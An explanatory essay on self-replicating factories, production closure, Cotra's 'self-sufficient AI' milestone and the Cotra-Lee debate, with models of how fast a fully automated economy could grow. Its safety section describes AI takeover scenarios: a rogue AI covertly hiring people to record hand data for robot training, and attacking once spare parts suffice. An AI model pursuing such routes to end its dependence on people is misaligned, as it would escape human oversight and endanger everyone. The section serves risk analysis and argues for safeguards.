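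Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) set out a plan for industry on the Moon in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They note that no business or industry on Earth makes a complete copy of itself. Instead, specialised sites supply one another. On the Moon, one laboratory could make the chips for every site, so a new mine wouldn't need its own lithography machine.

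Large networks of this kind already exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) argues that the factories of the United States prove a manufacturing system can produce more of its own kind. It also cites Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and limestone from the company's own mines and quarries into steel, glass, engines and finished cars. But a plant that makes every part of a car doesn't necessarily make its own presses and lathes, and American chip factories now import their most advanced lithography machines. The world economy is a safer example because it imports nothing and makes everything it needs, as long as human labour counts as part of the system.

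### Closure

Closure is the share of a production system's needs that it can meet itself. NASA's study divides it into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can process materials in every way needed to build itself, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control the whole process. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but relied on people on Earth to control it would lack information closure.

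The study also covers whether the system can make enough of each part, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory that makes perfect bearings, but only half as many as its machines wear out, will gradually run out of working machines.

The effect of closure on growth is easiest to see in money:

output = imports / (1 − closure).

| Closure, by value | Imports per $100 of output | Output per $1 of imports |
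|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $2 |
| 90% | $10 | $10 |
| 99% | $1 | $100 |
| 99.9% | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

If outside suppliers can provide at most $1 billion of parts a year, a system with 90% closure can produce at most $10 billion of output a year, while one with 99% closure can produce $100 billion. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the ceiling as much as a tenfold increase in supplies would. At 100% this ceiling disappears, though the system still needs raw materials, energy and space.

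If closure stays the same, imports have to double each time output does. Metzger and colleagues found that if industry on the Moon grew exponentially, even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch there within a few decades. On Earth, a company can sell some of its output to pay for imports, so partial closure does little harm while suppliers can keep up. It limits growth when suppliers can't expand fast enough or refuse to sell. The same is true of human labour, because the hours technicians work are also an import to a network of machines.

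Published closure figures often measure weight or the number of parts, so they don't belong in this table. NASA cites studies of space manufacturing that put achievable closure at 90% to 96%, but those studies focused on how much material a rocket would have to carry. Chips weigh almost nothing and cost a lot, so in a factory with 96% closure by weight, the imported 4% could still account for much of the value.

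### The last few per cent

NASA's study calls the missing 4% to 10% "vitamin parts" because a system needs them in small amounts and can't make them. Its examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle explain that chips are usually the first parts listed because a machine weighing several tons makes chips that weigh a few ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. Importing the chips takes far less material than importing or building the machine.

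Each gap can also open new ones. To stop importing chips, a system needs lithography machines, which need special lenses and lasers, and it needs extremely pure gases and chemicals, which need their own plants. Suppose a factory contains *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines with an average of *m* further kinds that the factory doesn't yet have. If the same is true of the further kinds, the total is

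*N* + *Nm* + *Nm*² + … = *N* / (1 − *m*).

A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, to 10,000 if *m* is 0.9, and without end if *m* is 1 or more. The real list must end, since the world economy contains a finite number of parts, but NASA concluded that the size of the smallest self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

Rare materials have a similar effect. NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms would supply over 90% of the elements it needed. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. Redesigning machines to use fewer elements could therefore raise closure more easily than learning to extract every element.

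The study didn't show that its own factory would reach full closure. The factory was designed to weigh 100 tons and copy itself in a year. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the factory would have about a million parts, so its casting robot would have to mould one every 30 seconds. Listing them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team based its argument on common types of part, such as bolts, shafts and springs. The team dealt with chipmaking separately, as a unit of about seven tons.

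Metzger and colleagues also leave chips until late. Their lunar industry first imports complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips. In the later stages, robots build lithography machines on the Moon. The whole plan requires launching only 12 to 41 tonnes. But Metzger and colleagues assume that robots will by then build such machines as easily as people do, which is the hardest part of the problem.

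RepRap, a working 3D printer from the University of Bath, made some of its own parts. In May 2008, a RepRap built from parts that an earlier RepRap had printed made its first part, a belt tensioner for itself. Jones and colleagues report that the printer made 48% of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners were 73% of all the parts, and including them lowers the share to 13%. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, thought that three new printing heads could help raise the 48% to 94%, but that the printer would not be able to make motors, some electronics and the heating element until the far future.

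People also had to assemble every RepRap. Its inventor, Bowyer, intended this, and compared the printer to clover and its owners to the bees that pollinate clover in exchange for nectar. About 2,500 of the machines and their close relatives existed after a year and a half. A machine with low closure can therefore multiply quickly if people want what it makes, but it stops multiplying when they lose interest.

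### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. She considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do, too vague to forecast. A self-sufficient population of AI systems, with chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This amounts to full closure with human labour counted as an import.

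The systems would have to repair their power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and chips, and find new materials when old sources ran out. They would also need to be in place already. AI able to run a power plant wouldn't meet the definition if people still did all the repairs and there were too few robots to take over that work.

Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not by early 2036. She expects companies to automate chipmaking and robotics at the same time as software, because doing so would make their output grow faster and cost less. AI companies are lightly regulated and quick to adopt new tools, so she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She also expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at once, as language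 models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three levels of automation. AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when removing all the people would no longer cut output to zero. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output.

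Suppose 100 machines make 30 new ones a year with human help, and ten of the 100 wear out each year. If they could make five a year without people, they would be adequate, but their number would still shrink. If they could make 12, they would be self-sufficient. If they could make more than 30, they would have reached supremacy, because human involvement would only reduce their output.

Supremacy in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, is a much stronger milestone than self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn physical skills, so the main remaining work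 would be installing it and building enough robots.

### Ten years or fifty

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He had once written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough to do so. Six years later the company that made them was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He suspected that reliability, repairs and thin profits had held them back.

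Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Most of his 50 years would therefore pass before that first robot exists. He doubts that today's hardware is close to matching the dexterity or durability of the human body, which can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor failed every week would be too expensive to keep.

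Repairs also affect how many people the machines need. If a million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took a technician two hours, the robots would need 50,000 full-time technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, about 1,000 technicians would be enough. Robots could eventually repair one another, but only if they were dexterous enough to do the technicians' work.

Lee's other main argument is that specialised machines will do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people will do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot for the last 1%. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI civilisation with millions of robots could need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because the leftover tasks are spread across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces.

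The number of people needed depends heavily on how spread out the machines are. Suppose 100,000 remote sites run day and night, and each needs a person for 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. That is only 3,000 eight-hour shifts of work a day, but someone has to be near every site, so it takes at least 100,000 people. Cotra's estimate of thousands of people is realistic only if robots can handle almost every odd job, or if the machines need few separate sites.

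Lee also points to tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but never write down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge first, and that capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where automation pays well, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain, where few companies would pay to record what the workers know.

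Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their minds within two or three years. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and the share of chipmaking and power generation that machines handle. She would push her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor.

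Evidence from 2026 gives some support to Cotra's view on two of these indicators. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, and robot control models improved at unfamiliar tasks. But most of the humanoids did little productive work, and makers publish little about repairs, which Lee considers just as important.

### What dependence on people means for safety

The milestone matters because some researchers worry that AI systems with goals of their own could try to kill everyone. Until AI is self-sufficient, such an attack would also destroy the AI, because power stations would fail, nobody would replace broken chips, and the computers would stop. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

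This gives an AI system that wants to keep running a strong reason not to cause human extinction. It offers less protection against a system that misjudges its own needs or doesn't care whether it survives. It also doesn't rule out a takeover that spares people's lives. Cotra thinks that AI could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work. The AI would then have a reason to keep those workers alive, but not to leave them free.

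People's labour would give them leverage only if they withheld it together. As long as AI needs tens of millions of workers in many countries, it would be hard to force or deceive them all, and a refusal in one vital industry could stop the others. If it needed only a thousand, coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. Cotra and Lee agree that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace them. Lee estimates a gap of a decade or longer, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate being directed this way.

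An AI might not need force to get people to work for it, since it could pay them. In *Import AI 480*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines a rogue AI hiring people to wear gloves that record touch and hand position. The workers, who might not know who their employer was, would do physical tasks while the AI gave them live instructions. The recordings would help it train robots, which could help end its dependence on human labour.

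If an AI system's machines could run for five years on spare parts, it could attack before they were fully self-sufficient, as long as it was confident of closing the remaining gaps within those five years. Outsiders would find this hard to judge, and Cotra expects a period in which nobody knows how replaceable the last human workers are. She therefore argues for putting safeguards in place before self-sufficiency is clear.

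### The trigger: closure in the hardest categories

This link would begin once machines could make everything they need in the last of the hard categories, such as advanced chips, precision bearings, pure chemicals and the machines that make them. An average across categories would be misleading, because a network that made 100% of what it needed in 19 categories but none of its chips would average 95% and still stop growing when it ran out of chips.

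Auditors could measure progress by tracing each category back to raw materials and recording what share of the work people did, including repairs and remote control. They would publish the machines' average share across all categories and their share in the least automated one. The trigger would be met when machines ran every category for a full year without human labour or outside parts, and made replacements faster than the equipment wore out. A rising share in the least automated category would give warning years earlier. Auditors could also estimate how many people the whole network needed, which is the number Cotra most wants to track.

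As of December 2026, no published audit gives either figure, and Cotra's tens of millions is a guess. The evidence suggests that the lowest scores are still far from 100%. People do much of the precision assembly even at UBTECH's new factory. In chipmaking, AI has its clearest record in design, which is only one step in making a chip.

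## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow assume that AI and robots can do all the work of production, from digging ore to repairing power lines. They don't try to show that this will happen. Binder calculates that physical output in such an economy could double roughly every year, whereas output now takes a few decades to double.

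Labour explains most of the difference. A country that built twice as many factories today wouldn't have the workers to run them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the robots needed to run them, it would be profitable to turn far more of the output into new factories.

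Economists who forecast small effects from AI usually start from different assumptions. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US economic output over a decade, but Binder objects that this analysis essentially froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Both results can be right because Acemoglu and Binder asked different questions. Binder also measures physical output, such as steel and electricity, rather than gross domestic product (GDP), because the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse if machines made nearly everything.

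### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought divide an industrial explosion into AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

While AI directs human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI runs their companies and tells each worker what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. Better instructions would make each worker about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the average (better than about 999 in 1,000) does 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Better management would make companies three times as productive, since a company two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. Together, these gains would raise output sixfold, and reaching tenfold would also require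 about 1.7 times as many people in physical jobs, who could include office workers replaced by AI.

The threefold gain from management looks optimistic, because a top company may have better equipment or a better location. Binder cites data on US factories in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of such differences to things AI could supply, such as good management and software. But a commenter on Forethought's note argued that the best workers may be many times better than average, in which case the estimate for workers is too low.

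Autonomous robot factories would replace human workers and build more factories like themselves. With nanotechnology, tiny machines would build things to atomic precision, and their size might let them copy themselves much faster than a factory could. One of the note's authors accepts that the robot stage might not happen if AI first learned to engineer small organisms or nanotechnology.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

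Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate for robot factories compares what factories produce in a year with what they cost. Their note gives the US figures in billions of dollars, including $5.4 billion for the buildings and equipment of all manufacturers, but the figures should be in trillions. Hotels and other accommodation alone held $588 billion of such assets in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. Manufacturers added $2.794 trillion of value to their materials in 2022, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data reported in Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States*.

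The slip doesn't change the result, because only the ratio matters. Factories worth $5.4 trillion that add $2.8 trillion of value a year take about 1.9 years to add as much value as they cost. Davidson and Hadshar expect very capable AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that the number of robots could initially double in roughly a year or less.

They also estimate the doubling time from a robot's payback time, which would be about five months. That is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company has to recover the cost of a factory in one year instead of ten, that part of the robot's cost rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of one to two years would also be very expensive. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, but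 cheap AI engineering and management shorten it to about one.

Both methods leave out suppliers. A factory's value added can't be turned into a second factory unless other industries deliver the steel, concrete and electricity, and those industries need more equipment too.

### How short could doubling times become?

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be quicker because producers learn from making more robots. To estimate how much quicker, they first work out how many robots the Earth could support. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts. If robots used 5% of that and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 10^14 of them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so production could grow about a billionfold, or nine tenfold increases. They then assume that the doubling time starts at a year and falls tenfold with every one to five of those increases.

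| Growth in production that cuts the doubling time tenfold | Final doubling time |
|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | About 6 days |
| 1,000-fold | About 9 hours |
| Tenfold | About 0.03 seconds |

No factory could copy itself in 0.03 seconds, so the last row mainly shows that a learning curve can't continue unchanged over such a range. The other rows can be checked against living things. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, so complex machinery made of common elements can reproduce that fast.

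The note originally treated such biological rates as an upper bound. A commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and one author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might find faster designs than evolution did. But the maximum growth rate could also be lower than a fruit fly's, because a useful replicator has to make the machines that make everything else, which fruit flies can't do.

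### Input-output tables

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's 2026 series on automated growth, includes suppliers by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His forecast was within a couple of percentage points. US officials now survey businesses every five years to compile the tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Other tables record how much equipment and building space each industry has and how fast both wear out.

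Together, these data give the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything. For each product,

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock,

where the capital stock is the amount of that product installed as lasting equipment.

An economy with two products, materials and machines, shows how the calculation works. Making one unit of materials a year uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires 2 installed machines. Making one machine a year uses up 0.4 units of materials and 0.2 machines (as parts, say) and requires 1 installed machine. A tenth of the installed machines wear out each year. Suppose the economy makes 100 units of materials and 200 machines a year.

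| | Materials | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100 | 200 |
| Used up in making materials | 20 | 0 |
| Used up in making machines | 80 | 40 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | 0 | 40 |
| Left for growth | 0 | 120 |

The materials industry needs 200 installed machines and the machine industry another 200, so the capital stock is 400. Adding 120 machines a year is growth of 0.3 a year. For continuous growth,

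doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate,

which gives 2.3 years.

No other mix of the two products allows faster steady growth. If the economy made 100 units of materials but only 100 machines, 40 units of materials would be left over each year for people to consume. Of the 100 new machines, 20 would be used up as parts and 30 would replace worn-out ones. The remaining 50 would add only 17% to the stock of 300 installed machines.

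Running the machines twice as intensively has a larger effect. The same output then needs 200 installed machines instead of 400. Only 20 wear out each year, which leaves 140 for growth. The growth rate is therefore 0.7 a year, and the economy doubles in about one year. If harder use also doubled the rate of wear, the growth rate would be 0.6 a year.

With several hundred industries, the same balance is

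*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, table *A* gives the inputs used up, *D* the replacements and *B* the capital needed. A computer finds the largest growth rate *g* at which all industries can expand together.

### Binder's results

Binder applies this method to 398 US industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The table gives annual growth rates as he adds each cost to the model.

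| Costs included | Today's working hours | Around the clock, with normal maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With robots and computing included and factories working around the clock, the growth rate is 0.79 a year, which means doubling every ten and a half months. Binder expects automated factories to fall between the last two columns, because robots can do maintenance faster than people but cutting tools still wear out and equipment has to cool.

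In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Making robots would account for only 1.4% of output, and running data centres for 0.5%.

By Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Growth would still be extremely fast, but this is a considerable slowdown, although Binder writes that it isn't significant. The estimate of the computing needed to replace each worker could also be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

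The results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser data and today's working hours. He considers the figures for Ireland and Britain unreliable. Without those two, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54.

The method uses much less detailed data on capital than on purchases. It gives each of the 398 industries the ratio of capital to output of one of about 70 broader groups. It therefore understates the capital needed by an industry with unusually expensive equipment, and could miss a bottleneck in advanced chips. The method also assumes that an industry can grow tenfold by installing ten times as much of the same equipment. That is reasonable for steel mills but less so for mines, where the best deposits run out.

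### Ores, oil and electricity

As miners use up the best ores, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper is the most worrying common metal. The average ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% now. Most copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would require mining roughly as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Binder estimates that in an economy five times today's size, miners would work ore with 0.25% copper and need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. At ten times today's size, the ore would hold 0.15% copper and they would need 3.3 times as much equipment.

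At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains of ore. Extracting the copper might then take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and motors wound with it are only about 30% larger. Iron and aluminium are plentiful enough that neither would run short. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year altogether.

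Ore may limit how much the economy can grow more than how fast it grows. A tenfold expansion is only 3.3 doublings, or little more than three years at one doubling a year. Binder says his estimates for copper probably become unreliable at about that point, so his growth rates describe the first few doublings much better than later ones.

Oil would run short sooner, after about two doublings, because building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. If oil and gas became five times as expensive to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

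An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear power need more equipment for the same energy. At the costs Binder expects for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power, a doubling time of about 17 months, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, a doubling time of about 18 months. The solar figure is too favourable because four hours of storage is far from enough for a reliable supply, as a commenter pointed out and Binder agreed.

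### Why construction delays matter more when growth is fast

A machine adds nothing to output until it is delivered and installed. At today's growth rates, a year's delay makes little difference. But if the economy doubles every year, a factory that takes two years to open will start production when the rest of the economy is four times as large as it was when the project began.

A simplified equation shows the effect. Let *a* be the growth rate without delay, and suppose that everything the economy makes takes *T* years to enter service. The capital arriving today comes from production *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gT*). The growth rate *g* therefore has to satisfy

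*g* = *a* × exp(−*gT*).

If *a* is 0.8 and *T* is half a year, *g* is about 0.59, since 0.8 × exp(−0.295) is about 0.6. The delay raises the doubling time from about 10 months to 14. The table also includes a longer delay and an economy whose machines are twice as productive.

| Growth rate without delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

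Doubling the productivity of the machines raises growth by about 65% if the construction delay is six months, but only by about 44% if it is two years. An economy that could otherwise grow faster gains more from building quickly.

In the full model, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which lower the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders keep installing materials until just before a factory opens. A six-month average therefore means the factory takes about a year to build. Factories normally take one to two years, but Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months.

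### How much would people consume?

The von Neumann rate assumes that people consume nothing beyond what production requires, as does Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. In the discussion of their note, one of them pointed out that only about 20% of output is reinvested today, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

Consumption can slow growth by more than its share of output, because worn-out capital has to be replaced first. In the two-product economy, 160 machines a year are left after production has used up its inputs. If people consumed half of them, 80 would remain. Replacing worn-out machines would take 40 of those, so the stock would grow by 40, or 10% a year instead of 30%.

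In Binder's example, an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. The consumption row in his table comes from a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. This consumption lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years. People would still become rich quickly, because the goods they received would also double every 2.2 years.

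He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start at the same size with a growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice the size of the second after two years. A commenter on his analysis doubted that people would want so much, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments can spend without limit on an arms race. Ordinary demand would also last for a while, though only for three or four doublings, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output.

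### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

An economy can't reach its maximum growth rate immediately, because it starts with the wrong mix of industries. The United States has plenty of shops, offices and houses, but machinery is only about 1% of its output. Binder models the change with a simplified version of the tables that has 71 industries, and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level.

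Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they start small and the rest of the economy could supply them. Electricity and other utilities would grow much more slowly, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses energy output as his measure of the whole economy. With factories running around the clock, no construction delays and nearly full reinvestment, energy output would double in 2.4 years. With realistic delays and consumption, it would take four to five years. The next doubling would take about half as long, because by then the economy would have nearly the right mix of industries.

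Saving more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can expand only so fast. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would gain a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and the materials in houses would be little help in building factories.

A small start would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler calculation, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the share were 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output would double in about five years. If it were only 0.1%, doubling would take about 12 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector grows exponentially.

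Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise early in the boom, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and building workers. More people might also work in factories until there were enough robots to replace them.

### Faster growth with existing methods

In the calculation so far, robots do everything exactly as people did it in 2017. Binder also estimates how fast the economy could grow if companies switched to other known methods that suit cheap robot labour. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

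Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and payroll departments, and this is the part Binder is most confident about. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years. A machine built to last 30 years would by then be a negligible part of the economy's equipment, so paying extra for durability would make little sense.

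Older production methods could also allow faster growth. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern mill does. That was a disadvantage once wages rose, but it would be an advantage if robots could supply labour cheaply. Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment.

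This range is less certain than the one-year estimate. Binder calls it a grab bag of separate effects. The calculation assumes that AI would cut construction times to the fastest on record and companies would no longer wait for permits. Some of its figures for how far companies could swap equipment for labour come from small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall of about 92%.

### The power supply as a speed limit

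An energy system has to produce the energy for its own expansion. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if a country used all its solar power to make more panels, the growth rate couldn't exceed

1 / energy payback time.

A commenter on Forethought's note objected to very short doubling times, citing a review that found payback times of one to four years for existing solar panels. By the formula, the minimum doubling time for an economy that ran on them would be between eight months and nearly three years. Binder's tables support the objection. In an economy that ran on today's solar technology, electricity would have a payback time of 1.6 years, much longer than any other industry's, and the whole economy would grow at a rate of about 0.48 a year.

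Another commenter replied that physics doesn't require such long payback times, since duckweed can double in a day or two using sunlight. Binder tested the idea by designing a solar power system for fast copying instead of long life. The panels would be thin plastic films that workers or robots roll out on the ground and replace after a year. Batteries made with iron ore would store power for the night. For a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, the energy payback time would be about ten days. The system's fastest doubling time would be about 16 days, which accounts for the factories that make the parts and the time it takes to build them.

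That is a limit for the power supply alone. The whole economy could grow more slowly, since robots or chips might take much longer to copy. The design also depends on technology that companies haven't yet deployed at scale. The panels use two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that water can damage. One of the battery's catalysts must last a year, but researchers have so far shown it lasting only hundreds of hours. Supplying about five times the world's present power use would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater could supply iodine and other designs might not need caesium. Still, the design shows that the payback time of today's panels isn't a physical limit, since much of their material is there to make them last 25 years.

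### Possible, but how likely?

Binder's calculation gives good reason to think that factories, mines and power stations could physically double within a year or two. Each industry in his tables already exists and uses methods that work at scale. Allowing for costlier mining, delays and consumption together lowers the growth rate by more than half, but the economy still grows many times faster than any has before.

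The calculation assumes full automation has already arrived, so it doesn't give a date, and it doesn't give a probability either. A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. But growth could also be slow after full automation if governments restricted it or if people preferred to consume most of the output. Before full automation, some tasks might be hard to automate and hold back the others.

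Binder thinks governments could slow the process, but that stopping it would be very hard. A state that banned the robots would lose the factories and profits to its neighbours, and a worldwide ban would have to hold in every country indefinitely. His argument is strongest once many countries can make everything they need. Until then, a few suppliers have a lot of control, because a country that can't obtain advanced chips, for example, can't easily build an automated economy.

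Competition would be intense because a short lead could become a large advantage. If output doubles every year, a country that starts growing two years before an equally large rival will produce four times as much, and that ratio will persist if the rival then grows at the same rate. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country with a quarter of world output could do so by doubling its output twice, if output elsewhere didn't grow.

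The size of the advantage depends on the doubling time. A two-year lead would make the leader's economy about 1.9 times as large as its rival's if output doubled every 2.2 years, and eight times as large if it doubled every eight months. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output less than doubles in the first two years, so the leader would produce less than twice as much energy as its rival when the rival started. The fourfold advantage would appear only once both economies had reached their full growth rate. Machinery grows sooner, however, so the leader might gain an advantage in weapons before its total output was much larger.

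### The trigger: industrial growth without more workers

A group of automated industries that grew quickly by reinvesting their own output would trigger this link. The tipping point would come when they could keep expanding without money or machinery from the rest of the economy.

To measure this, statistics offices could keep separate accounts for mines, power stations, builders and factories that use less than 5% of the human labour they used before. The accounts would record how much equipment these industries supplied to the rest of the economy and how much they received from it. The trigger would be met if, for two years, these industries supplied at least as much equipment as they received and their physical output grew by at least 25% a year, a rate that would double it in about three years.

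As of December 2026, national accounts don't separate automated production in this way, but manufacturing as a whole is far from growing that fast. US manufacturing output, adjusted for inflation, rose by 0.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* (2026). At that pace, output would double in about 20 years.

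## How the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Output could double every year or so if machines did all the work of production. If they did only 95% of it, the economy's growth rate might depend on the other 5%. Economists call a task a weak link if it stays slow and limits total output even when all the others speed up.

### Two results of automating 95% of the work

Suppose 100 people build houses. Each house takes 100 tasks of equal length, and each person does one of them. Machines then take over 95 of the tasks and can do as much of that work as the builder wants. If the 95 freed workers can all do the five remaining tasks, 20 people will work on each task instead of one, and the builder can finish up to 20 times as many houses. But if the remaining tasks are electrical work and none of the freed workers can do it, the same five people will still have to do it all, and the builder will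 finish no more houses than before.

The example assumes that nothing can make up for a missing task. In practice, producers can often adjust a little, such as by choosing a design with simpler wiring. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much they adjust. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they use inputs in fixed proportions, and when it is 1 or above, no task is essential.

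The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain when machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts and the rest of the economy carries on as before:

output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where *s* is the share of total costs that those tasks used to account for. In the housebuilding example *s* is 95%, so 1 / (1 − *s*) is 20. If the freed workers also move to the remaining tasks, the result is another 20 times larger.

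| Elasticity | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Both housebuilding cases are in the first row. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the US economy. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so at that value even unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by a little under 20%. This assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all took up the remaining jobs, with no extra equipment, GDP would rise by about 48% in the same model.

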